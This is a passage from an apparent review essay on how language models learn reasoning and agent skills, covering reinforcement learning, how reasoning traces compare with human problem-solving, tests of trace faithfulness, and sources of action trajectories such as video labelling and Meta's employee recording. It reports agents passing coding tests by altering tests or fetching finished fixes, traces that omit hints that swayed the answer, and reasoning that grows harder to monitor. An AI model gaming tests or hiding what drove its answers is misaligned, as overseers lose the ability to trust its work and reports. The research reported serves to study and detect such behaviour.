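Studies of what changes inside the network are less persuasive. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, that reinforcement learning appears to build from scratch. One responds to the phrase introducing a final answer and another to "we can write". These features could reflect a new style of presentation just as easily as a new ability to reason.

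The two sides may be describing different amounts and kinds of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mostly draws out existing abilities and that longer training can add modest new ones. After training seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, though that rise alone doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities or used old ones more reliably. The review on reward modelling describes the debate as unresolved, but suggests that reinforcement learning is most likely to produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of what the base model can do. For someone using the model, an ability that appears once in a trillion attempts might as well be absent. Whether training adds abilities or draws out existing ones matters more to developers, who need to know whether to improve the pretraining text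 or the problems used for reinforcement learning.

### Model-written reasoning in newer training data

Base models may also have learned to reason from other models. Guo and colleagues did not deliberately pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base on model-generated text, but they found that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so these answers could not have included o1's reasoning, though they could have taught the model to write solutions step by step.

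Newer base models have no such cut-off. Anyone can run R1 and post its traces online, and some developers, including those of Olmo 3, add written-out reasoning to mid-training on purpose. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2025 essay by Maini about OpenAI models that "think out loud" without being reasoning models. The essay's title connects this behavior with a rise in reasoning data between 2023 and 2025.

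This makes recent experiments on base models harder to interpret. One of the cues in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* is a blank line followed by "Okay", and two of the three sample traces that Guo and colleagues print from R1's training data also begin with "Okay". A base model that starts reasoning after this cue may be imitating traces that reinforcement learning produced in an earlier model. To find out what people's writing alone can teach, researchers would have to repeat these tests on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots were widely used.

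## How learned reasoning traces differ from human reasoning

How human a reasoning trace looks depends on which record of human work it is compared with. A published solution contains what its author chose to show readers, a think-aloud transcript contains some of what a person said while working, and a response time measures only how long the person took. Traces look very different from published solutions and rather more like transcripts. On some tasks, traces are also longer when people need more time.

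### Beside a published solution

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 60 AIME problems. In a separate pass, the same model scored how strongly each line backtracked on earlier work. One problem comes down to finding the smallest positive whole number $m$ for which $m^4 + 1$ is a multiple of 17², or 289. In one trace, the model tries $m = 2 + 17t$ and reaches an equation with −16 on its right-hand side.

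| What the line does | Words from the trace | Backtracking score |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a test for the equation | "must be divisible by 17. Let me check" | 15 |
| Finds that −16 fails the test | "has no solution?" | 60 |
| Notices a conflict with a theorem | "But that contradicts the Hensel's lemma condition?" | 60 |
| Doubts the earlier work | "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps." | 70 |
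| Guesses where the error is | "our mistake must be in expanding" | 60 |

The suspicion is correct. The right-hand side should be −17, because 2⁴ + 1 is 17, and the equation then has a solution. However, the model's final answer was 134, which meets the condition but is not the smallest number that does. A published solution would list the four possibilities below 289 (110, 134, 155 and 179) and give 110 as the answer, with no reason to mention −16.

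The model repeats "wait", puts question marks after statements, and switches from "my error" to "our mistake" in the next line. It uses ordinary mathematical vocabulary, whereas R1-Zero's traces mix English and Chinese. The traces are also very long, averaging 8,743 words on the 2024 problems and 9,646 on the 2025 problems.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi studied when backtracking helps, counting two or more backtracks within 500 words as a burst. At a moderate threshold, correct traces on the 2024 problems averaged just under two bursts and wrong ones nearly five. The first backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces, after about 2,000 words instead of 3,000. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of lines backtracked if the answer was right and 21% to 25% if it was wrong. Early backtracking is therefore compatible with success, but repeated late backtracking is associated with wrong answers.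 Some of the difference may be due to problem difficulty, since hard problems produce more wrong traces and probably more backtracking. The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and data.

Readers find such traces tiring. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared traces from DeepSeek's R1 with three tidier alternatives: GPT-4o-mini's summaries of the R1 traces, its explanations of them, and short program-generated traces that pick out the relevant facts and are guaranteed to be correct. Traces of all four kinds accompanied right answers to questions about which events happened at the same time. For each kind, 25 people rated five examples.

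| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1 traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Program-written traces | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues had already fine-tuned four small models on each kind. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program-written traces, which people liked best, were among the worst. The summaries and explanations are the closest thing here to polished solutions, so the result supports the view that tidying removes something useful to a learner, though it doesn't identify what. Length is one possible explanation, because the summaries had to be under 100 words, and a model trained on long traces has more text to learn from and writes more before it answers. People didn't find R1's traces unintelligible, since their rating of 3.46 is above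 the middle of the scale.

Ratings like these measure only one kind of legibility. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers define the term inconsistently, because some ask people whether they can interpret a trace and others ask an AI judge. A trace can read smoothly from line to line while skipping a step that only a strong model could fill in.

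### Trimmed traces

In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that complete traces are not the best ones for training models. They fine-tuned models on whole traces, on the beginnings or ends alone, and on traces with the middle cut out, and averaged the scores over AIME, MATH and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and training problems | Whole trace | Beginning | End | Beginning and end |
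|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 problems | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 100,000 problems | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 100,000 problems | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

Hwang and colleagues often saw repeated checks, backtracking and needless elaboration in the middle of reasoning traces. They also replaced parts of existing traces with text that a model wrote itself, then measured how predictable the original answer was. Replacing the middle made the answer slightly more predictable, lowering its perplexity from 1.54 to 1.52, while replacing the beginning or the end made it less predictable.

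The gains are modest. For the largest model, most of the improvement came from AIME, where it solved little more than one extra problem out of 30. In that experiment the researchers also cut off untrimmed traces at 20,000 tokens, so the longest ones lost their endings. Some of the benefit of trimming may therefore come from keeping the end.

This finding complicates the argument that learners need the exploration that finished text leaves out, because some of that exploration seems unnecessary. However, Hwang and colleagues aimed to remove only about 20% of the tokens, so what remained was still far from a polished solution and would have included plenty of false starts.

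### Beside people thinking aloud

A transcript of someone thinking aloud is a fairer comparison for a reasoning trace, since both contain hesitations and changes of mind. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise: ten word problems, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. People recruited online talked through randomly assigned problems, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen open models each solved all 30, producing 450 traces. GPT-4.1 then scored every text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal, as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

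One problem describes a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant spoke as the person affected and said it hurt because "timely texting is important to me". The model Olmo-3-7B began "Okay, so I need to figure out what's going on with this friend" and analysed the situation as somebody else's. Its response was more than twice as long. Both concluded that the friends had different styles of communication.

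Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' traces than in people's. But people showed more awareness of their circumstances and their own abilities. Some of the difference arises because people thinking aloud tend to leave well-practised steps unsaid.

The texts differed more when the answers were wrong. These are average scores, adjusted for length.

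| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People who got a problem wrong often became incoherent or said they were bad at this kind of problem. A model's failed trace was almost as coherent as a successful one, so a reader has less warning that something is wrong. The near-absence of checking was a better clue.

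Rezazadeh and Davoodi found more backtracking in wrong traces, which seems to contradict the last row, but they measured how often backtracking happened and when, whereas Li and colleagues scored only whether a trace contained any. A model that never backtracks may leave an error uncorrected, and one that backtracks repeatedly may be failing to find a solution.

People and models also responded differently to the open-ended cases. Compared with the word problems, people talked slightly more about their goals and their own limits, while models mentioned both less and checked their work much less. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work from training on problems with checkable answers, and so check less when there is no answer to recompute.

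In a larger collection of traces, models most often started by deriving an answer. Successful traces more typically began by picking out the relevant features of the problem. When Li and colleagues gave models written instructions based on the order of steps in successful traces, the five strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems. The five weakest lost an average of 3.6 points across all problem types, perhaps because the instructions were too hard for them to follow.

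These comparisons have several weaknesses. A language model labelled the reasoning, and it may recognise reasoning more readily when it is written in a model's style. For problems without a fixed answer, the judge compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could mark a sensible answer wrong for being unlike a model's. At least nine of the 15 models had learned from R1's output, directly or through another model, so the 15 are not independent examples of how models reason.

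### Beside how long people take

Researchers can avoid interpreting a trace's words by comparing its length with human response times. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people short puzzles from a set of 160. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to choose the better explanation, which was that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

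Longer puzzles take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before correlating people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' traces. The correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, which means trace length accounted for about 5% to 30% of the remaining variation in response times. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step, and the difference from R1 was not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced the correlations.

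People and models also tended to fail on the same puzzles. People were right 82.5% of the time on the puzzles R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on the ones it missed, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that people take longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers are in digits, but not detectably longer when they are in words. The larger of two open OpenAI models also wrote significantly more tokens when sums in digits involved carrying, whether it was set to low, medium or high effort.

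The correspondence does not hold for every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items built around invented words and found no general relationship between reasoning tokens and human response times, although one model, o4-mini, used more tokens on the items that people took longer to answer. The correspondence can also fail on easy but unfamiliar problems. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a small model trained on complicated mazes. When given a space with no walls, where the route is obvious, it often wrote an extremely long trace and failed to solve the problem.

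Even where the correlation holds, it is weak evidence that people and models reason alike. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compared them on content-moderation dilemmas, points out that two systems with different internal workings can spend effort in similar ways if each adapts to the task.

### Beside how people learn a game

Response times are weak evidence of how somebody learns from experience. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models on simple video games whose rules the players had to discover. The people saw coloured shapes, and the models read a text description with the same information plus some general hints about such games. The models could reread their earlier reasoning as they played.

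The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while two conventional reinforcement-learning programs needed orders of magnitude more. After the first win, people took a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, and the models took 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had described a shorter one in their own traces. Larger models did this less. People solved 75% of levels and the models solved between 11% and 65%, but people had a time limit of 60 seconds per level, whereas the models had a limit on steps.

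Botos and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity predicted the players' brain activity about ten times as well as the reinforcement-learning programs' internal activity did. They switched off the models' written reasoning for this comparison, so the result is not evidence that the traces resemble human thought. They attribute the match to how the models represent the state of the game.

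### Whether a trace shows how the answer came about

A trace could closely resemble human reasoning and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that computation in full, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly.

Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by adding a hint to a question. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks B. The researcher then asks again, adding that a colleague is fairly sure the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence about people was similar, since it relied on influences that participants failed to report.

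In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models did not always mention the hints that had influenced them. In a larger test, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed an open model.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The traces mentioned the hint in almost 88% of cases, while somebody who read only the answers would have missed most of its influence. But the study searched for keywords, and a trace can mention a hint, such as a colleague's opinion, without identifying it as a reason for the answer. Results depend heavily on how the traces are scored. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same traces in two ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

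Hints test only whether a trace leaves something out. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the model needs what the trace contains. They cut a trace off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded $p_k$, the probability it gave to its eventual answer. Causal importance is

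$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it writes anything and stays that way, the score is 0. If it jumps from 10% to 90% halfway through, the score is about 0.27, measured in bits.

Their second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model reading the trace gives the same answer with and without the original question. If it does, the trace contains enough to determine the answer.

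Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The trace's causal importance, meaning its effect on the answer, fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On 18, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had practically settled on its answer before writing the trace. For matrix puzzles, its traces shrank to vague plans even as its accuracy rose. On the tasks where both measures ended low, the trace had little effect because the model didn't need one, and a model trained to answer directly did about as well.

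Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The decline was also avoidable. Fine-tuning on a few good traces beforehand raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

A trace can score low even when the model needed it to reach the answer. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest re-checking it, the trace would score only about 0.05, although the first tenth was essential. The measure may therefore undervalue the long, repetitive traces that R1 and Qwen3 write.

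### The dispute over calling traces thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking" and stop treating them as explanations for users. Their strongest evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small models on mazes and the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve them. Even when the models found correct routes, their traces were often invalid. The researchers then paired each training maze with the steps for a different maze. Models trained entirely on these mismatched traces were still highly accurate. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed matched and mismatched traces, which suggests that the traces' consistency mattered more than their content.

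Kambhampati and colleagues also object to DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero's "aha moment". They write that a person who says "aha" may have had a sudden realisation, but that for the model's next step, the only change is one more token in its context. This shows less than they suggest, because a small addition to the context can matter. Writing 10,569 during a long multiplication also adds very little, but it changes what the model can work out next. It would take experiments to find out whether "aha" has a comparable effect.

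They worry most about misplaced trust. In a study they cite, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the trace or a summary of it. They recommend verifying the answer. They also say that forcing traces into readable English can hold a model back, and cite R1. DeepSeek's scores show only a temporary setback, since accuracy fell after fine-tuning on the rewritten traces but ended slightly above R1-Zero's after further training.

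The case for reading traces is strongest on hard tasks, where a model has to write out intermediate results because it cannot solve the problem without them. *Think Fast* (2026) gives some support for this. The more tokens o3-mini used on a question, the less accurately models answered it without a trace, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. Yu and colleagues found that traces became more important on the tasks with the largest gains in accuracy, which also fits this argument.

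Even when a model needs to write something down, it doesn't have to write it legibly. Training that rewards right answers leaves it free to drift into abbreviations or a private notation, and Kambhampati and colleagues expect readable passages to become rarer as such training continues. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may make sense to people, and they don't extend their criticism to research into how traces help the model. Their opponents need not claim that a trace is complete. Someone looking for misconduct can learn a lot from a trace that mentions copying the answer from a hint, even if other traces omit the same thing. But neither the hint tests nor the maze experiments support treating a clean trace as proof of sound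 reasoning.

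## Action trajectories and why agents lack them

A reasoning trace contains only text, but an agent that books flights or repairs software also has to act, for example by clicking a button or running a test. To learn such work by imitation, it would need trajectories that pair each observation, such as a screenshot, with the action someone took next, and the web has few of these.

Text already contains the actions to imitate, because each next word in a document is one. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that chess, Go and StarCraft also have large collections of labelled games from online platforms, whereas navigating websites, using Photoshop and booking flights have no large, commonly available source of labelled data. Someone who finishes a picture in Photoshop may publish it, and perhaps instructions for making one like it, but few readers would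 want a list of the mouse coordinates. A full recording of somebody's working day would also contain private messages.

### A help page and a screen log

Suppose an office worker has a list of 412 customers, some of whom appear twice. She needs a list that has each customer once, with up-to-date details. A help page for her spreadsheet program might read:

> Click any cell in the list. On the Data menu, choose Remove Duplicates. Tick the columns to compare, then click OK.

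A log of her screen and her actions might look like this.

| Step | What the screen shows | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The list, sorted by name | Opens the Data menu and chooses Remove Duplicates |
| 2 | A box with every column ticked | Clicks OK |
| 3 | "No duplicates found" | Closes the message and scrolls through the list |
| 4 | Two rows with the same email address and different phone numbers | Opens the box again, unticks every column except the email address, and clicks OK |
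| 5 | "37 duplicates removed, 375 rows remain" | Looks up a customer who recently changed his number |
| 6 | The old number | Undoes the removal |
| 7 | All 412 rows | Sorts the newest entries to the top and removes the duplicates again |
| 8 | 375 rows, with the new number | Saves the file |

An agent that knew only the help page might stop at step 3 and report that the list had no duplicates. It would have no example of somebody doubting that message, finding out why the program had missed the repeated customers, and trying again. The help page also gives no reason to look up a particular customer, which is how the worker discovers that the program has kept the wrong rows. The instructions end at "click OK" and leave out the worker's last step, checking the result.

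Other pages fill some of these gaps. A model might learn from a forum thread, for example, that the program compares every ticked column. But threads often describe the problem in words without showing the person's screen, so a model could learn the remedy and still fail to recognise from a screenshot that it applies.

### Inferring actions from video

Screen recordings on YouTube show the middle column of such a log but usually not the last. OpenAI's announcement of the Minecraft work describes online videos as "a record of what happened but not precisely how it was achieved". Baker and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model to recover the missing actions. The model infers an action from the screen before and after it. If the Data menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, somebody probably clicked "Data".

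The inverse dynamics model and the policy, which has to play the game, predict the same action $a_t$ from different information:

$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \qquad\qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the video. The policy takes only the frames so far as input, so it must infer what the player wants to do. The inverse dynamics model also takes later frames, and only has to learn how the game responds to keys and mouse movements. Baker and colleagues found that it could learn from about a hundredth as much data.

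They tested the method on Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them:

1. Contractors played while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. The best inverse dynamics model used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. On recordings left out of training, it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.
3. The researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos online and kept about 70,000 hours of suitable play.
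4. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action, and the researchers trained a policy on the labels by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The policy learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks, and sometimes turn the planks into a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44.

This resembles the attempts to infer latent thoughts from web pages, since both work backwards from something visible. But Baker and colleagues could check their model against the true actions in the contractors' recordings, and no such check exists for what a web page's author was thinking.

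Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary computer use in *VideoAgentTrek*. They trained an inverse dynamics model on recordings of people's screens, clicks and keystrokes, then ran it on 39,000 YouTube tutorials to produce 1.52 million steps, or about 39 per video. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on these steps and then on human demonstrations. Their main test was OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 desktop computer tasks. The model solved 9.3% of them after training on the demonstrations alone and 15.8%, or about 24 more tasks, after training on the videos as well.

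The inferred actions were rough. The model detected about 70% of the actions in tutorials it had not seen. Reviewers accepted 65.8% of 500 predictions of an action's details, such as where somebody clicked or what they typed. If the two kinds of error are independent, the method recovered fewer than half of the actions correctly. The model did worst on single key presses, detecting only 8% of them in test recordings, presumably because a keyboard shortcut such as "copy" may change nothing on the screen.

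Lu and colleagues also claim that long videos taught the model to persist through failures. Their evidence is that its score rose from 14.1% to 15.8% when they let it take 50 steps instead of 20, while the model without video training stayed at 9.3%. That rise is only about six tasks, and tutorials are an unlikely place to learn recovery, since a presenter can rehearse or cut out mistakes before uploading. A tutorial on removing duplicates would probably show steps 1 and 2 of the worker's log, using a list chosen so that they succeed.

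In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained their inverse dynamics model without recordings of people. They had a program browse live web pages and saved about 600,000 actions, with the screens before and after each one. The model labelled 91.7% of test actions correctly, including positions and typed text. But the test came from the same automated browsing, and the model may have been less accurate on the 53,125 videos they applied it to, many of which show desktop programs. Even at 91.7% accuracy, only about 18% of 20-step records would be free of errors.

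Song and colleagues provide better evidence that accurate labels matter, because they compared two ways of labelling the same videos. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model already trained to use computers, rose from 27.3% to 31.1% on OSWorld-Verified after further training with their labels. With labels from an earlier method, which labelled 72.3% of test actions correctly, its score fell to 23.8%, lower than with no further training.

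They also tried showing relevant videos to OpenAI's o3 while it worked. With the frames alone, its score stayed at 21.8%. Adding the inferred actions raised it to 23.0%, and adding a written reason for each action raised it to 24.3%. Each gain amounts to only a few tasks, but two other models showed a similar pattern.

AI models, rather than the presenters, wrote the reasons. Song and colleagues used Google's Gemini, and Lu and colleagues used GPT-5, which worked from the screens before and after each action. GPT-5 also received what the presenter said in the minute before and the minute after. This narration is the closest thing in either project to a think-aloud protocol, but presenters are explaining the task to viewers, much as writers of rationales explain it to readers.

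None of these small models was close to the best of its time. In Song and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9% without videos and 45.5% with them. Jedi, a system that combines o3 with a smaller model that locates things on the screen, went from 50.6% to 52.8%. Those scores date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. The studies therefore show what videos add to a weak agent, but we can learn little from them about how much a current one would gain.

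### Recording people at work

Developers can record actions instead of guessing at them. Song and colleagues describe AgentNet, a collection of 22,000 tasks that took six months and more than $32,000 to record and label, or about $1.45 per task. They regard this as a serious obstacle to collecting millions of trajectories. Yet a million tasks at the same price would cost about $1.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. It may be harder to find people who do varied, difficult work and will let someone record it.

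An employer already has such people. Google trained its DIDACT models on logs of its programmers' work, and in April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began collecting a much broader range of data. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company told staff it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on US employees' computers. The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and take occasional screenshots. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

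LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that models need real examples of how people use computers in order to help with everyday tasks. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Reuters also mentioned that Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its staff worldwide, which gave employees reason to wonder whether agents would replace them.

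The programme met resistance from the start. Jacobs's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* reports that most employees had to take part. More than 1,600 signed a petition to end it, according to XYZ's *Meta wycofała się ze śledzenia pracowników. W ten sposób chciała trenować AI*, a Polish article based on the Guardian's reporting. They argued that collecting such data raised serious privacy concerns and undermined trust at work. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes and allowed limited opt-outs for staff who handled sensitive work, according to HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026).

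Later that month, employees across the company turned out to have access to the collected data. The exposed data included private conversations, transcriptions and information about performance, according to Jacobs, who cites screenshots seen by Business Insider. Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the most severe. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported on 22 June that the company had paused the programme. Meta said it was investigating and had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. On 15 September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended.

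Meta's recordings would have been more accurate than actions inferred from video, but they were not full trajectories. If the software took a snapshot only occasionally, many clicks had no matching picture of what the employee saw. In the spreadsheet example, the software might record the click that undid the removal but miss the old phone number that prompted it. The June concessions would also have made the data less representative. Employees are most likely to pause a recorder during awkward or confidential work, and anyone who knows it is running may work differently.

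According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, which relays a report by Wired, OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI asked contractors to describe tasks from past or current jobs and upload the documents, spreadsheets, presentations or code they had produced. For the spreadsheet task, OpenAI would receive a description of the task and the final list of 375 customers, but none of the steps in between.

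The secondhand accounts differ on what the files are for. eWeek describes them as a human baseline for testing OpenAI's models, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says they will help both train and evaluate models. Either way, OpenAI would not be recording people at work. A request paired with a good result suits evaluation well because it shows what somebody wanted and what a competent person delivered, and a model can then work out the steps itself.

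Uploading past work raises another problem of consent, because a presentation that a contractor agrees to share may contain information that belongs to a former employer or client. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove private and proprietary material, but contractors would still have to recognise what was confidential.

### Keeping the runs of other models

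Developers can also give tasks to existing agents and keep records of what they do. Zeng and colleagues did this with GLM-4.6 for daVinci-Dev, and others have since done it on a much larger scale. In *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI describe how they produced 1.1 million trajectories for a model with 30 billion parameters:

1. They collected 260,000 pull requests and turned 220,000 of them into tasks. Each task has a working copy of the project, an instruction, and tests that check the result.
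2. They kept a task only if its tests failed on the original code and passed on the programmer's real solution. They then removed that solution and the project's history from the copy.
3. Small and medium-sized open models attempted every task in nine harnesses. This produced about 2 million runs.
4. After filtering, they kept 1.1 million runs with an average length of about 91,000 tokens.

Every action in these records comes with the output the agent saw before it. Because the runs are long, many probably include failed tests and repairs, even if the agent eventually succeeded. Tutorials and tidied commit histories tend to leave out these failures and repairs.

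Building the tasks was harder than running them. For example, one test required a function with a particular name, but the instruction described only what the function should do, so the test would reject a correct solution that used another name. Agents also passed tests without solving the problem, by downloading the finished code from the internet, installing a version of the software that already contained the fix, searching the disk for a solved copy, or altering the tests. SII and Xinxu AI used other agents to look for this cheating, because a model trained on these runs would learn it.

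With records from other sources, the collection came to 134 billion tokens. SII and Xinxu AI call it a "first-class data source for pre-training", but they used it only in the long-context stage, after most of the model's 11.8 trillion training tokens. Other developers would call that mid-training. After light fine-tuning, the model had the highest average score on four agent tests among the models they compared, but those models differed in their data and training methods, so the result doesn't show how much the trajectories contributed. Singhal and colleagues' comparison of training with and without agent traces is better evidence that such records help.

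IQuest Research did the same thing because, according to its report *IQuest-Q1* (2026), suitable trajectories are rare and concentrated in a few kinds of task. It used selected trajectories as models of realistic behaviour and ordinary pretraining documents to widen the range of subjects. It built more than a million tasks from code repositories, had an agent attempt each one, and kept the valid and complete runs for mid-training.

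IQuest Research also chose which tokens in a record the model would learn to predict. A developer could use this to have a model read an agent's mistake but learn only the correction, although IQuest Research does not say that it did. To track progress, IQuest Research measured how well the model predicted unseen records of competent agents, which is still a test of imitation, though of other agents rather than people.

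### Building environments for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone else's trajectories, because the agent learns from its own attempts, as R1-Zero did. The developer must supply an environment with a resettable copy of the software, an instruction, and a way to score the result. SII and Xinxu AI's programming tasks have all three, so developers could use them for reinforcement learning too. After mid-training, IQuest Research trained its model this way on synthesised tasks.

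The agent still has to succeed occasionally, which is very unlikely by chance in Minecraft. To collect one log, a player facing a tree has to attack it for 60 actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half of the time would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Baker and colleagues' randomly initialised agent never learned to collect logs. Their agent that started from the policy trained on videos learned to make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes to make diamond tools.

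The agent also received human knowledge through its reward. Baker and colleagues rewarded it for each item on the way to the pickaxe, so it didn't have to discover that it would need planks and a crafting table. Somebody who knew the game had listed the intermediate goals, as a help page would.

### Cost, realism and consent

| Source of experience | Main cost | Realism | Consent | Whom the agent imitates |
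|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions inferred from video | Training a model to label them | Real software, but edited demonstrations and uncertain labels | People chose to publish the videos, though rarely for this purpose | People |
| Recordings of people | Wages, privacy protection and staff goodwill | High, except for work that people hide or leave out | Contractors can decline, but most Meta employees had to take part | People |
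| Runs by other models | Building tasks, computing time and checking for cheating | Real code, with artificial instructions and tests | Nobody has to be watched, though the tasks come from people's projects | Other models |
| Reinforcement learning | Building environments and running many attempts | Depends on the environment and the scoring | As for runs by other models | Nobody directly, but the agent usually starts from imitation |

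Runs by other models are easiest to collect in programming, because projects often come with tests. Videos and recordings cover a far wider range of work, including office tasks that no program can easily score. This may be why Meta risked a dispute with its staff for data that its engineers could partly have generated by running agents.

The spreadsheet task shows how much a developer would have to know to write a scoring program. A program that checks for 375 rows with no repeated email address would pass the list at step 5, although the worker looked at that list and undid it. Checking the phone numbers as well would catch the error, but the developer would first have to learn that they mattered. The help page doesn't mention them, and a finished list would show only which number she kept, while her log also shows her rejecting the old one.
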